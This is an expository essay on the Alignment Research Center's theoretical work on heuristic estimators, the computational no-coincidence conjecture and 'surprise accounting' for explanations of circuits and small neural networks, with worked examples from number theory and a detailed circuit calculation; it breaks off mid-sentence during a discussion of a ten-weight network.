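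Ignoring the covariances would also avoid negative estimates for squares, but it would discard good evidence. If A and B have a covariance of 1, as do C and D, and all four average 0, we have strong reason to expect ABCD to average about 1. This reasoning sometimes fails, but if that were grounds for returning 0, there would be little reason for an estimator to use any heuristic argument.

### What a fast estimator cannot do

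An estimator can respect proofs if we give up something else. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the 2022 authors, constructs an estimator for circuits that is linear and respects proofs. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates with one input fixed at 0 and at 1. The estimator checks the proofs in Π, collects the inequalities they establish, and adds the equations that linearity imposes. It then uses a standard optimization method to find numbers that satisfy all of these constraints at once. The procedure takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

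But many sets of numbers may satisfy the constraints, and the method returns whichever it happens to find. Neyman considers taking the centre of all the solutions instead. For three circuits about which nothing is known, this correctly estimates the probability that each outputs 1 as 1/2. Suppose we add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when all three do, along with the inequalities that hold between its probability and theirs for any circuits. These inequalities give no information about the original three, yet the estimate for each of them moves from 1/2 to 14/25, so this version violates the requirement about irrelevant arguments.

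Neyman proves that no polynomial-time estimator can be linear, respect proofs, and keep every estimate of a probability between 0 and 1, unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal. The last requirement seems modest, since probabilities themselves lie in that range. PP includes the problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. If P equaled PP, it would also equal NP, which few specialists believe.

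This is compatible with respect for proofs, which requires an estimate to satisfy a bound only once someone has supplied a proof of it for that particular circuit. Any one impossible estimate can be corrected this way, but not all of them at once. So it may be possible to stop cumulant propagation from giving negative estimates for squares, but any fast estimator that keeps the other two properties will still give impossible estimates of some kind.

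### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Neyman's construction shows that an estimator can meet the two most exact requirements on the 2022 list and still return arbitrary numbers, which suggests that the list is too permissive in some respects. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues look for a further property that would rule out more estimators. They start from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, just as a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today.

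The running example is the sum Y of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 changes it to 90.5. A proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is exact. A single proof can move the estimate away from the right answer, as the first one did, but the estimate should not drift in a predictable direction.

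The paper calls the simplest formal version *iterated estimation*. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y; Π); Π′) = G(Y; Π′).

For instance, if the estimator is given only the proof about √101 and its current estimate is 90.5, then its estimate of what it will return once it is also given the proof about √102 should be 90.5. The equation is modeled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, under which the average of one's future expectations equals one's present expectation.

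A more demanding version, *error orthogonality*, concerns a second quantity X. It requires that

G((Y − G(Y; Π)) · G(X; Π₁); Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. In words, the error in the estimate of Y should show no correlation with an estimate of X that uses only arguments already in Π. If Y tended to come out too low whenever the estimate of X was high, adding some multiple of that estimate would improve the estimate of Y, and the estimator should have done so already.

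These equations are attractive but of little help in finding an estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation without any reasoning, by looking for expressions of the form G(Y; Π) and returning G(Y; Π′). The paper leaves open whether that trick is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. Even the simplest instance of either equation also contains the estimator's own code, so a designer can't use either one to work out what the estimator should return on a simple input.

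To avoid the self-reference, Christiano and colleagues tried measuring an estimator's errors over a fixed probability distribution of expressions Y. They call an estimator G *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − G(Y; Π))·X is zero. Suppose the expressions have the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ has an average error of zero, and its error is uncorrelated with the estimate. But the error is 2c₁, which is correlated with c₁, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁.

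Accuracy also suggests merging two arguments' estimates by linear regression, the usual method of fitting a weighted sum to data. It chooses the weights so that adding a further multiple of either estimate would not reduce the average squared error. Tests of this idea on two problems had difficulties in both cases.

One was the average product of several normal variables with average 0. For four variables, this is a sum of three terms, one for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For twenty variables, there are 654,729,075 terms. An argument may be able to add up a large share of these quickly by exploiting some pattern. If two arguments do this for different terms, the merged estimate should add their results. If they cover the same terms, it should count the result only once. If they share only some terms, the weight given to each result depends on how many they share. The paper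 proves that computing this overlap can be as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, a problem with no known fast method. Sampling can approximate the overlap well enough when the arguments are not near-duplicates, but the general case is open. The paper conjectures that no fast method, linear or otherwise, merges such arguments with perfect accuracy.

The other problem was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the entries, and adds up the products over all such choices. Different presumptions of independence give quick estimates from the row totals, the column totals or the grand total. Regression can merge all three, with weights fitted to tables of random normal entries, but the result can be impossible. Take a 3 × 3 table with a 10 in one cell and 0 everywhere else. The permanent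 is 0, as are the estimates from the row and column totals. The estimate from the grand total is about 8.2, and the regression subtracts roughly 30% of it, giving −2.5, even though a table without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

A natural alternative for such tables is to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the grand-total estimate. This gives 0 here and is never negative, but it is not accurate in the paper's sense, which is a reason to doubt the definition of accuracy at least as much as the estimate. The authors consider the choice of distribution an even greater weakness. It is arbitrary, because nobody drew the network under study from a population of similar networks. They gave up on accuracy as a substitute for their original equations. They still think a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but they had no formal version of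 this idea that satisfied them.

### Whether logic and statistics belong in one formalism

The search for a heuristic estimator that meets the requirements may have failed because none exists. Logic is about what follows from what, while statistics uses simple models that treat most quantities as unrelated apart from a few obvious common causes. Such models work well for both prime numbers and epidemics, but that may show only that simple models are a good first guess. On this view, logic and statistics both apply to the twin primes without being a single subject, just as chemistry and information theory both apply to DNA. Moreover, the independence of two parts of a circuit is a mathematical claim that somebody has to justify case by case. An estimator that simply assumed independence would amount to ordinary logic with extra axioms.

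One researcher reached roughly this conclusion after about three months on a work trial at ARC, and later withdrew much of it. The change came from thinking about how to explain fully why a circuit does something that a random function would almost never do. In one example, a circuit has several parts, all of which always output 0. One part searches a range of numbers for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and outputs 1 if it finds any, which it never will because the hypothesis is true. Another part depends on only three input bits, which have eight possible settings. A randomly chosen part of this kind would output 0 on all eight with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256, which is no great coincidence. A complete explanation of the circuit needs both the truth of the Riemann hypothesis and this probability.

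The withdrawal was partial. The researcher still expects any fully general theory to fail on true statements that have no proof, and on cryptography, which can make a circuit behave strangely for a reason nobody can find without a secret key. The researcher also still thinks the twin primes are a misleading way to promote work on neural networks, and that ARC would do better to study particular systems under particular assumptions.

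ARC's case for a single formalism rests on the way mathematicians already argue. In each example that Christiano and colleagues give, the presumption of independence is the only uncertain step and the rest is valid deduction. The two can also affect each other, as with Fermat's equation for cubes, a³ + b³ = c³. The simple heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, but only about three among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and closer analysis shows that every large solution must arise in this way from smaller ones. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0 once the estimate accounts for this relation between solutions. This is good evidence that people combine the two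 kinds of reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they follow one general rule when they do.

ARC's plans had meanwhile become more statistical. At the end of the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues propose treating an explanation of a network as a probability model of the activity inside it. One could, for example, fit a normal distribution to each layer, though they expect to need something much richer. A good model would need to be consistent from one layer to the next and account for the behaviour being explained.

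No estimator published since then appears to meet the 2022 requirements. Under ARC's later conjecture, the matching sampling principle, the test is instead whether a mechanistic estimate, given suitable advice, can be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

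## Whether every surprising regularity has a reason that can be pointed out

ARC relies on the belief that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a better one exists that would correct it. In its 2026 post, ARC applies this to a neural network whose behaviour is far from the estimate that works for random networks. Such a network must have some structure that explains the difference, and in principle somebody could point it out to an estimator. If some regularities held for no reason, an estimator could keep giving wrong estimates with high confidence, however much advice it received.

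ARC calls this belief the no-coincidence principle, a name it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

### How Gowers explains belief without proof

A mathematical statement is already true or false, so it is not obvious what mathematicians mean when they call one "probably true". In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) suggests that they are judging whether a reason is likely to exist. In his view, an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics only if there is a reason for it, so a mathematician who can't imagine a reason for some coincidence concludes that it won't happen.

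One of Gowers's examples is the belief that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as it would among random digits. When he wrote, nobody could even rule out that the digits are all 0 or 1 from some point on. His case for normality is that any bias would need a reason, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. No bias appears in the trillions of digits that have been computed.

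Gowers treats Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, similarly. Computers had checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but the early cases might be unrepresentative. He is more impressed by how many ways each even number can be written as such a sum. If the primes are random apart from their known patterns, even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers, with similar corrections for other small factors. The actual counts match these predictions closely.

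This is more than induction from examples. The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., and someone who saw only the twelve nines might guess that it is a whole number. The reason for the nines also explains why they stop. The number is the sum of 640320³, 744 and further terms that are tiny but not zero.

Gowers limits his principle to "natural" statements, which roughly means those that can be stated without arbitrary constants. A trained network is defined by a very long list of arbitrary-looking constants, so his principle gives little support to the claim ARC needs. ARC has to replace naturalness with a condition that also covers networks.

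### Soundness

Christiano and colleagues had proposed a version of the idea in 2022, as a property of estimators. Suppose someone presents arguments against a statement φ until its estimated probability is close to zero. The statement is *heuristically plausible* if further arguments can always bring the estimate back above some fixed positive level. In symbols, with Π′ standing for any larger set of arguments that contains Π,

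inf over Π of ( sup over Π′ ⊇ Π of G(φ; Π′) ) > 0.

An estimator is *sound* if every true statement is heuristically plausible.

This is demanding for statements about all whole numbers, even though a probability of one in a billion would do. Suppose the estimator gives each number n from 2 upwards an independent chance of 1/n of breaking some rule. The chance that the rule holds up to N is then 1/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. If the chance of an exception is 1/n² instead, the rule holds for every number with probability 1/2. So when a rule is true of every number, a sound estimator needs an argument that exceptions become rare quickly enough to keep this probability above zero.

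There are also cheap ways to be sound:

- An estimator could refuse to give any statement a probability of zero until it sees a disproof. It would then keep every true statement alive, whether or not the statement had a reason.
- It could defer to the longest argument it has seen, so that any objection could be overturned by a longer reply, good or bad.
- It could give even odds to any rule that has held in enough cases. That is induction, which reveals nothing about why the rule holds.
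- It could always reserve some probability for reasons that nobody has found yet. But the question is whether those reasons exist.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider soundness interesting only for deductive estimators that are reasonable in other respects. They doubt that anyone could prove that an interesting estimator is sound, because the proof would have to rule out every grand coincidence.

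They also ask how low a probability a true statement may reasonably be given. Some true statements should get a tiny probability. For example, if a number's binary digits are effectively random, one of the 2ᵏ possible statements about its first k digits is true, but no argument can show which one. The proposed floor for a statement k bits long is ε·2⁻ᵏ, where ε is a small constant. If an estimator's probabilities are well calibrated, the expected number of true statements below the floor, across all lengths, is at most ε.

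ARC counts bits to decide which coincidences should have a reason, whereas Gowers uses naturalness. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten should be true for no special reason. ARC expects a reason only when a coincidence is too unlikely to be explained by the number of places one could have looked for it.

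### Cubes, primes and axioms

The estimated chance that Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution is 100% for n = 3, but there is no solution. Let a be the larger of a and b, so that aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. That range contains aⁿ whole numbers. About (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are nth powers, and a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches for each a is about (2^(1/n) − 1)/aⁿ⁻². For n = 4, summing this over all a gives the 2.8% chance of a solution mentioned earlier. The chance is 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n together.

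For n = 3 the expected number of matches is about 0.26/a. The sum of these terms grows without limit, though so slowly that a hundredfold increase in the range adds only about one. The resulting estimate of 100% falls to 0 because, as mentioned earlier, every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. The identity that links them is this: if a³ + b³ = c³, then x³ + y³ = z³ as well, where

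x = a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹,
y = −a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹,
z = 3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶).

Mathematicians noticed the identity centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem.

A lack of small solutions does not always have such a reason. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, but the simple heuristic estimate predicts infinitely many, thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

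People observed Chebyshev's bias long before they could explain it. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and one would expect the two kinds to be equally common. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that remainder 3 is slightly more common. Up to 100, 13 primes leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Up to a million, the counts are 39,322 and 39,175. Primes with remainder 1 first outnumber the others at 26,861, but they lose the lead immediately. Hardy and Littlewood showed that the lead changes infinitely often, as *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) notes, but on a logarithmic scale remainder 3 seems to be ahead more than 99% of the time.

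More primes leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4 because the even split applies to primes and their powers counted together, with the square of a prime counting half. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so these squares make up part of the total for remainder 1, and fewer primes are needed to make up the rest. There are 167 such squares up to a million, which predicts a lead of about 84 for remainder 3. The actual lead is 147, but it fluctuates a great deal.

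This reason lacks a full proof, because the known proofs of the bias assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis proved in November 2026 concerns the primes as a whole, but comparing the two kinds of primes requires a generalization of it and further assumptions.

Christiano and colleagues predict that mathematicians will eventually find a heuristic argument for every regularity of this sort, usually within months or years of serious work. They believe most well-studied regularities already have one, but nobody has counted, and without a formal standard "explained" means only that mathematicians feel convinced. Christiano and colleagues say the argument about squares went unrecognized for many decades, so Chebyshev's bias fits their prediction except for the speed.

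The best candidate they know for a counterexample is the consistency of strong axiom systems such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is consistent if no chain of deductions from its axioms ends in a contradiction, and Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The obvious heuristic argument suggests that ZFC is inconsistent, because there are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely does. If ZFC is consistent, a sound estimator needs some argument that gives consistency a nonzero probability.

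One possible reason to expect ZFC to be consistent is that starting from the empty set and repeatedly forming the set of all subsets builds a collection that comes close to satisfying all the axioms. The collection would satisfy them completely if a set of a certain enormous size existed, but the authors don't know whether an estimator should treat that as likely. Another possible reason is that ZFC can prove any finite selection of its own axioms consistent, and a contradiction would use only finitely many. An estimator that took the mere existence of a good argument as evidence might infer from this that the whole system is consistent. Löb's theorem prevents proof systems from relying on their own soundness in this way, but it does not obviously apply to estimates. The authors think it is premature to decide the question before anyone has a working estimator.

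### Reasons that are not short proofs

If a reason had to be a short proof, the no-coincidence principle would probably be false. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) replies to Gowers that, if NP and coNP differ, a great many logical truths have only extremely long proofs. Either the principle is just a useful rule of thumb, or some truths have good reasons but no short proof. He suggests that the Riemann hypothesis might be one of these truths, since its many unexpected consequences in other fields are a kind of evidence for it.

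DeDeo also sees a drawback to separating reasons from proofs. Mathematicians use their hunches to choose which intermediate claims to prove next, and a true claim they can't prove is of little use to them. This matters less to ARC, which wants reliable estimates and doesn't need theorems.

His apparent counterexample is weaker. The function li(n) approximates the number of primes up to n. It is too high for every n that anyone has checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often. DeDeo regards the location of the first switch as an unexplained coincidence and cites an upper bound of e^(e^(e^79)). That bound is long out of date, and the first switch is now known to come before 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The long run of overestimates also has a reason, which is again that li(n) approximates a count that includes the squares of primes at half weight.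 The exact point where fluctuations first outweigh this effect may need no further explanation.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

"Outrageous" coincidences are hard to argue about in general, so the Alignment Research Center formulated a precise version of the principle in 2023, which Eric Neyman published in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits.

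Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

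Neyman's suggested random circuit has n² layers of n gates each. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is drawn from the 8! = 40,320 ways of shuffling the eight settings of three bits.

If such a circuit behaves like a random shuffle, property P is extremely unlikely. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one in a million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million should do so. The chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), or 10^(−455,000). Fewer than 10^(70,000) circuits have the prescribed shape, so we should not expect even one to have property P by chance.

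Yet some circuits do have property P. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros into n ones, and the reason is plain from its design. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some feature that can be pointed out in a short text.

Earlier versions failed. ARC first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could test for that without advice by running a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit are also nearly constant, so it would be no coincidence if one always output 1.

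### Why the verifier is allowed mistakes

A proof verifier must never accept a false statement, whereas V may accept some circuits that lack property P. An example from Neyman shows why it has to. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. Such a circuit therefore has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every one that has the property, and it will presumably accept the other 63% too, because they look the same. The conjecture permits this because random circuits hardly ever leave a third of their bits unchanged.

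If V had to reject every circuit without property P, its advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC thinks is false. Neyman suspects that even the weaker conjecture, if true, can't be proved from ZFC, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. He still hopes someone could write down a verifier that very probably works.

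The tolerance for mistakes also makes the conjecture less informative. A verifier could start by accepting any circuit with unusual proportions of the different gates, even though this does little to explain why the circuit has property P. Neyman acknowledges that V might work even if the advice doesn't describe any structure, and thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

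### Attempts to settle it

Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture as of early December 2026. In the LessWrong discussion, Neyman reported that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

ARC did prove a similar statement about triangles in random networks of points. If each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability 1%, three groups of 10,000 points produce a million triangles, give or take two thousand. When a network has far more triangles than chance would produce (upwards of ten million at this size), there is always a short text that identifies the excess, and a verifier can check it in time proportional to the number of connections. Almost no random network has a text that the verifier would accept. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings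 were too simple to reveal much and moved on to circuits.

ARC has also generated small reversible circuits with property P at random, and reports that the reason each one had the property was obvious on inspection. This is the only direct evidence for the conjecture, and it may not carry over to large circuits, which have far more room for obscure structure.

One critic in the same discussion objected that most facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. ARC agrees, but replies that most such facts are not surprising. For example, some program has to stop after exactly 100 steps. The critic answered that any system of heuristic arguments will have its own version of Gödel's unprovable statements, which will look like coincidences from inside the system. Christiano and colleagues had examined several self-referential statements in 2022 and found none that rules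 out soundness. But they had no estimator to examine, so they could not show that one would avoid the problem.

De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to the share of circuits that lack property P, though the verifier may become much slower. ARC's researchers did not see why the assumption should hold. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false but notes that it would be hard to refute. If NP equaled coNP, an exact verifier would exist, so a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ.

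### Random neural networks

Random neural networks often fail to behave like random functions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that whether they do depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with 0. Because its output is never negative, even unrelated inputs become more similar at each layer. In a very wide random ReLU network, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have correlations of about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers. In a deep network, the outputs become nearly identical.

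Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU makes its average zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution. Correlations then shrink with each layer, from 0.5 to 0.43 to 0.36 and on towards zero. Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations shrink to zero for a nonlinear activation function exactly when its average over such inputs is zero, provided that the network's width grows fast enough with its depth (exponentially, for most functions). One can ask the same question about these networks as about circuits, with property P replaced by the condition that no input in a large set makes every output negative.

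They have not answered it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suspects that a network meeting such an unlikely condition would typically do so for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". If he is right, inscrutable networks could be common, and ARC would have much less reason to expect explanations of trained ones. Neyman has written that a refutation might lead ARC to change its research direction.

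Even a proof would leave a gap, because it would concern rare properties of random networks, while training selects weights for their behaviour. In one sense a trained network always has an explanation. ARC's 2026 post says that the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But repeating the training is a very slow way to check a claim about the trained network, and ARC needs advice that an estimator can use quickly. Even if such advice exists, finding it is a separate problem. The post says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and its author would treat continued failure as "a huge red flag".

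## Measuring how much an explanation explains

An argument can be valid and still explain very little. For example, someone can prove that a circuit outputs 1 on every n-bit input by running it on all 2ⁿ inputs and listing the results. Christiano and colleagues accept the list as a deductive argument and even as an explanation, but a bad one. It leaves unexplained why all 2ⁿ separate checks came out as 1, which is no less surprising than the circuit never outputting 0.

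Lookup tables raise the same problem. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the proposed explanation is a table of the questions and their answers. If the network follows a general rule, the table misses it, but if the network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no better explanation. A useful measure has to distinguish between these cases.

### Surprise in bits

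The measure that ARC proposed in 2024 is called surprise accounting. It borrows from information theory, in which an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. One coin toss that lands heads is worth 1 bit, and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The score of an explanation is a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. A feature of the system that was equally likely to be present or absent adds 1 bit, while a feature that follows from others already counted adds nothing. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a compact proof and the looseness of its bound. Unlike those, both terms are in bits, so they can be added, and a lower total means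 a better explanation.

With no explanation, the 1,000 correct answers carry 1,000 bits of surprise. The table removes all of that surprise but is itself 1,000 bits long, so the total is still 1,000 bits. A 50-bit rule that predicted every answer would be far better. But if no explanation has a lower total than the table, ARC considers the table good enough.

Christiano and colleagues had sketched a cruder score in 2022, log G(φ; π) − |π|, where |π| is the length of the argument π for a statement φ. This treats every step as a coincidence, which they thought unreasonable because some steps are more surprising than others. Rearranging an equation, for example, makes the argument longer but involves no coincidence.

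### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs. In the top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the last two results. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same 8 inputs. A final gate joins the halves, for a total of 15 AND or OR gates. NOT gates sit on some of the 30 wires leading into these gates. The arrangement looks random, but every input anyone tries gives TRUE.

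Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs might as well give TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

The explanation can start with the final gate being an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because the gate could equally well have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four settings of its two inputs, so the chance of TRUE rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit of explanation gives a total of about 107.25. That bit removes about 150 bits of surprise, although it falls far short of a proof.

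The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the 8 pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other 7 pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Including this pattern in the explanation takes 15 bits, one for each pair.

The first gates in the two halves therefore receive exactly opposite inputs, a correlation of −1. If two corresponding gates are of different types, one AND and one OR, their outputs are also opposite. If they are of the same type, their outputs agree half the time. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gate types, so both cases are equally likely and the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again at each of the next two layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both inputs to that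 gate are FALSE is then (1 − 0.125)/4, or about 0.219, so the chance of TRUE is 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits. Adding the 16 bits used so far gives a total of about 107.17. The new pattern reduces the surprise by barely more bits than it takes to describe.

The last pattern is that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating AND and OR, the bottom half is now the negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR is too.

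| What has been noticed | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here is a proof, but it doesn't have to be. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random.

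### When to stop looking

An explanation with a total surprise of 23 bits might still not be the best one available. To test this, ARC proposes comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of optimization, which accounts for 10 bits of good luck in the chosen circuit. If the total surprise matches the optimization, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

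The answer is known for the example because ARC built the circuit. It chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. A circuit of this shape involves 45 yes-or-no choices, one for each gate and one for each wire that might carry a NOT. The construction left 21 of them to chance and fixed 24. The explanation needs 23, only one bit fewer, because a NOT on both wires into the final gate would have worked as well as none.

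The same count shows why the search could not have ended at 107 bits. There are only 2⁴⁵ circuits of this shape, so a coincidence that unlikely would almost certainly not occur in any of them. This argument applies the no-coincidence principle on a small scale.

Training a network also selects some weights over others, but it's hard to say by how many bits. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit. For ten weights of 32 bits each, the limit is 320 bits, which may be much too high.

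### Searching by gradient descent

ARC hoped to automate the search for explanations by choosing a general form with adjustable numbers, then using gradient descent, the method of small adjustments used to train networks, to lower the total surprise. In the circuit, these numbers could label each pair of wires "same" or "different". For a real network, they might belong to a statistical model of its internal activity. ARC expected to have to run this search while the network was training, so that the explanation could account for how training had shaped the weights, including any backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

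A search that accepted only immediate improvements could discard part of the best explanation. If someone noticed the circuit's 7 pairs of opposite gates before the pattern of NOT gates, the correlation between the halves would still average out to zero. The total would rise from 107.25 to 114.25 bits, so the search would reject the pairs. ARC's post does not discuss how to avoid this.

Another problem, raised by a reader, is that it isn't clear what the explanation should explain in a large network. The example circuit is known to always output TRUE because its 256 inputs are easy to check, but whether a large network ever misbehaves is still an open question. ARC replied that one could start from a fact established by sampling, such as that the network misbehaves on fewer than one input in a million. The best explanation of that fact might imply a much lower rate. In the circuit, the 23-bit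 explanation is probably still the best one for the weaker claim that the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it shows that the output is TRUE on all of them.

### What counts as a coincidence

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only 1 bit. ARC answered that it had considered only two types of gate and treated them as equally likely. The calculation depends on a *reference class*, a population of circuits from which this one might have come, and ARC conceded that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

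The choice of reference class changes the numbers. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, counting NOTs as part of the gate. If all 16 were equally likely, identifying the final gate as an OR would take 4 bits, and so would matching each of the 7 gates in the bottom half to its partner. The full explanation would then take 32 bits instead of 23. This is still far below 256, so the ranking doesn't change in this case. The stopping rule is more sensitive to the choice because it compares absolute numbers, and the optimization has to be counted against the same reference class as the explanation.

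ARC wanted to allow explanations that use different reference classes, several at once, or even subjective ones that correspond to no exact probability distribution. In 2024 it described the arbitrariness in the choice of reference class as an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting and said the core issue was unresolved. The attempt to define an estimator's accuracy ran into much the same problem.

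The program that produces the estimate can also hide information. For example, an estimator could have a single switch that selects between guessing 50% and running all 256 inputs to report the exact result. Choosing the second setting takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise, so this "explanation" beats the one that took 23 bits. Counting computation as well as bits would penalize this estimator, but then someone has to decide how many operations are equivalent to one bit.

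### The resemblance to older scores

Statisticians have long balanced the complexity of a model against how well it fits. Under the principle of minimum description length (MDL), they prefer the model that gives the shortest message when they write down the model and then the data with the model's help. The Bayesian information criterion is similar. Halved and converted to bits, it is

(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L)

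for a model with k fitted parameters, n data points, and a probability L of producing the data. ARC pointed out the likeness to this criterion itself.

When readers asked what surprise accounting added to MDL, ARC answered that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. MDL selects a model for a set of data. If the data are the 256 inputs with their outputs, it selects a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This circuit describes the data perfectly but doesn't explain why the original circuit, with its 15 gates, does the same thing. Surprise accounting takes the original circuit as given and measures how well an explanation accounts for its output.

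The reply is convincing but incomplete. MDL also needs a language for writing down its models, and the choice of language affects the description lengths much as the choice of reference class affects the surprise. Surprise accounting has the same problem, and it also requires deciding which steps of an argument are coincidences.

Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, have applied MDL to sparse autoencoders, which are interpretability tools that describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They argue that choosing the shortest description, instead of the one with the fewest active features, may avoid needlessly splitting one feature into several.

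### Counting the surprise in trained networks

The clearest application to a trained network is in ARC's January 2026 post on AlgZoo. The network has ten weights. It reads two random numbers in sequence and is trained to identify the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

The network gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive but take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. ARC counted the surprise as follows:

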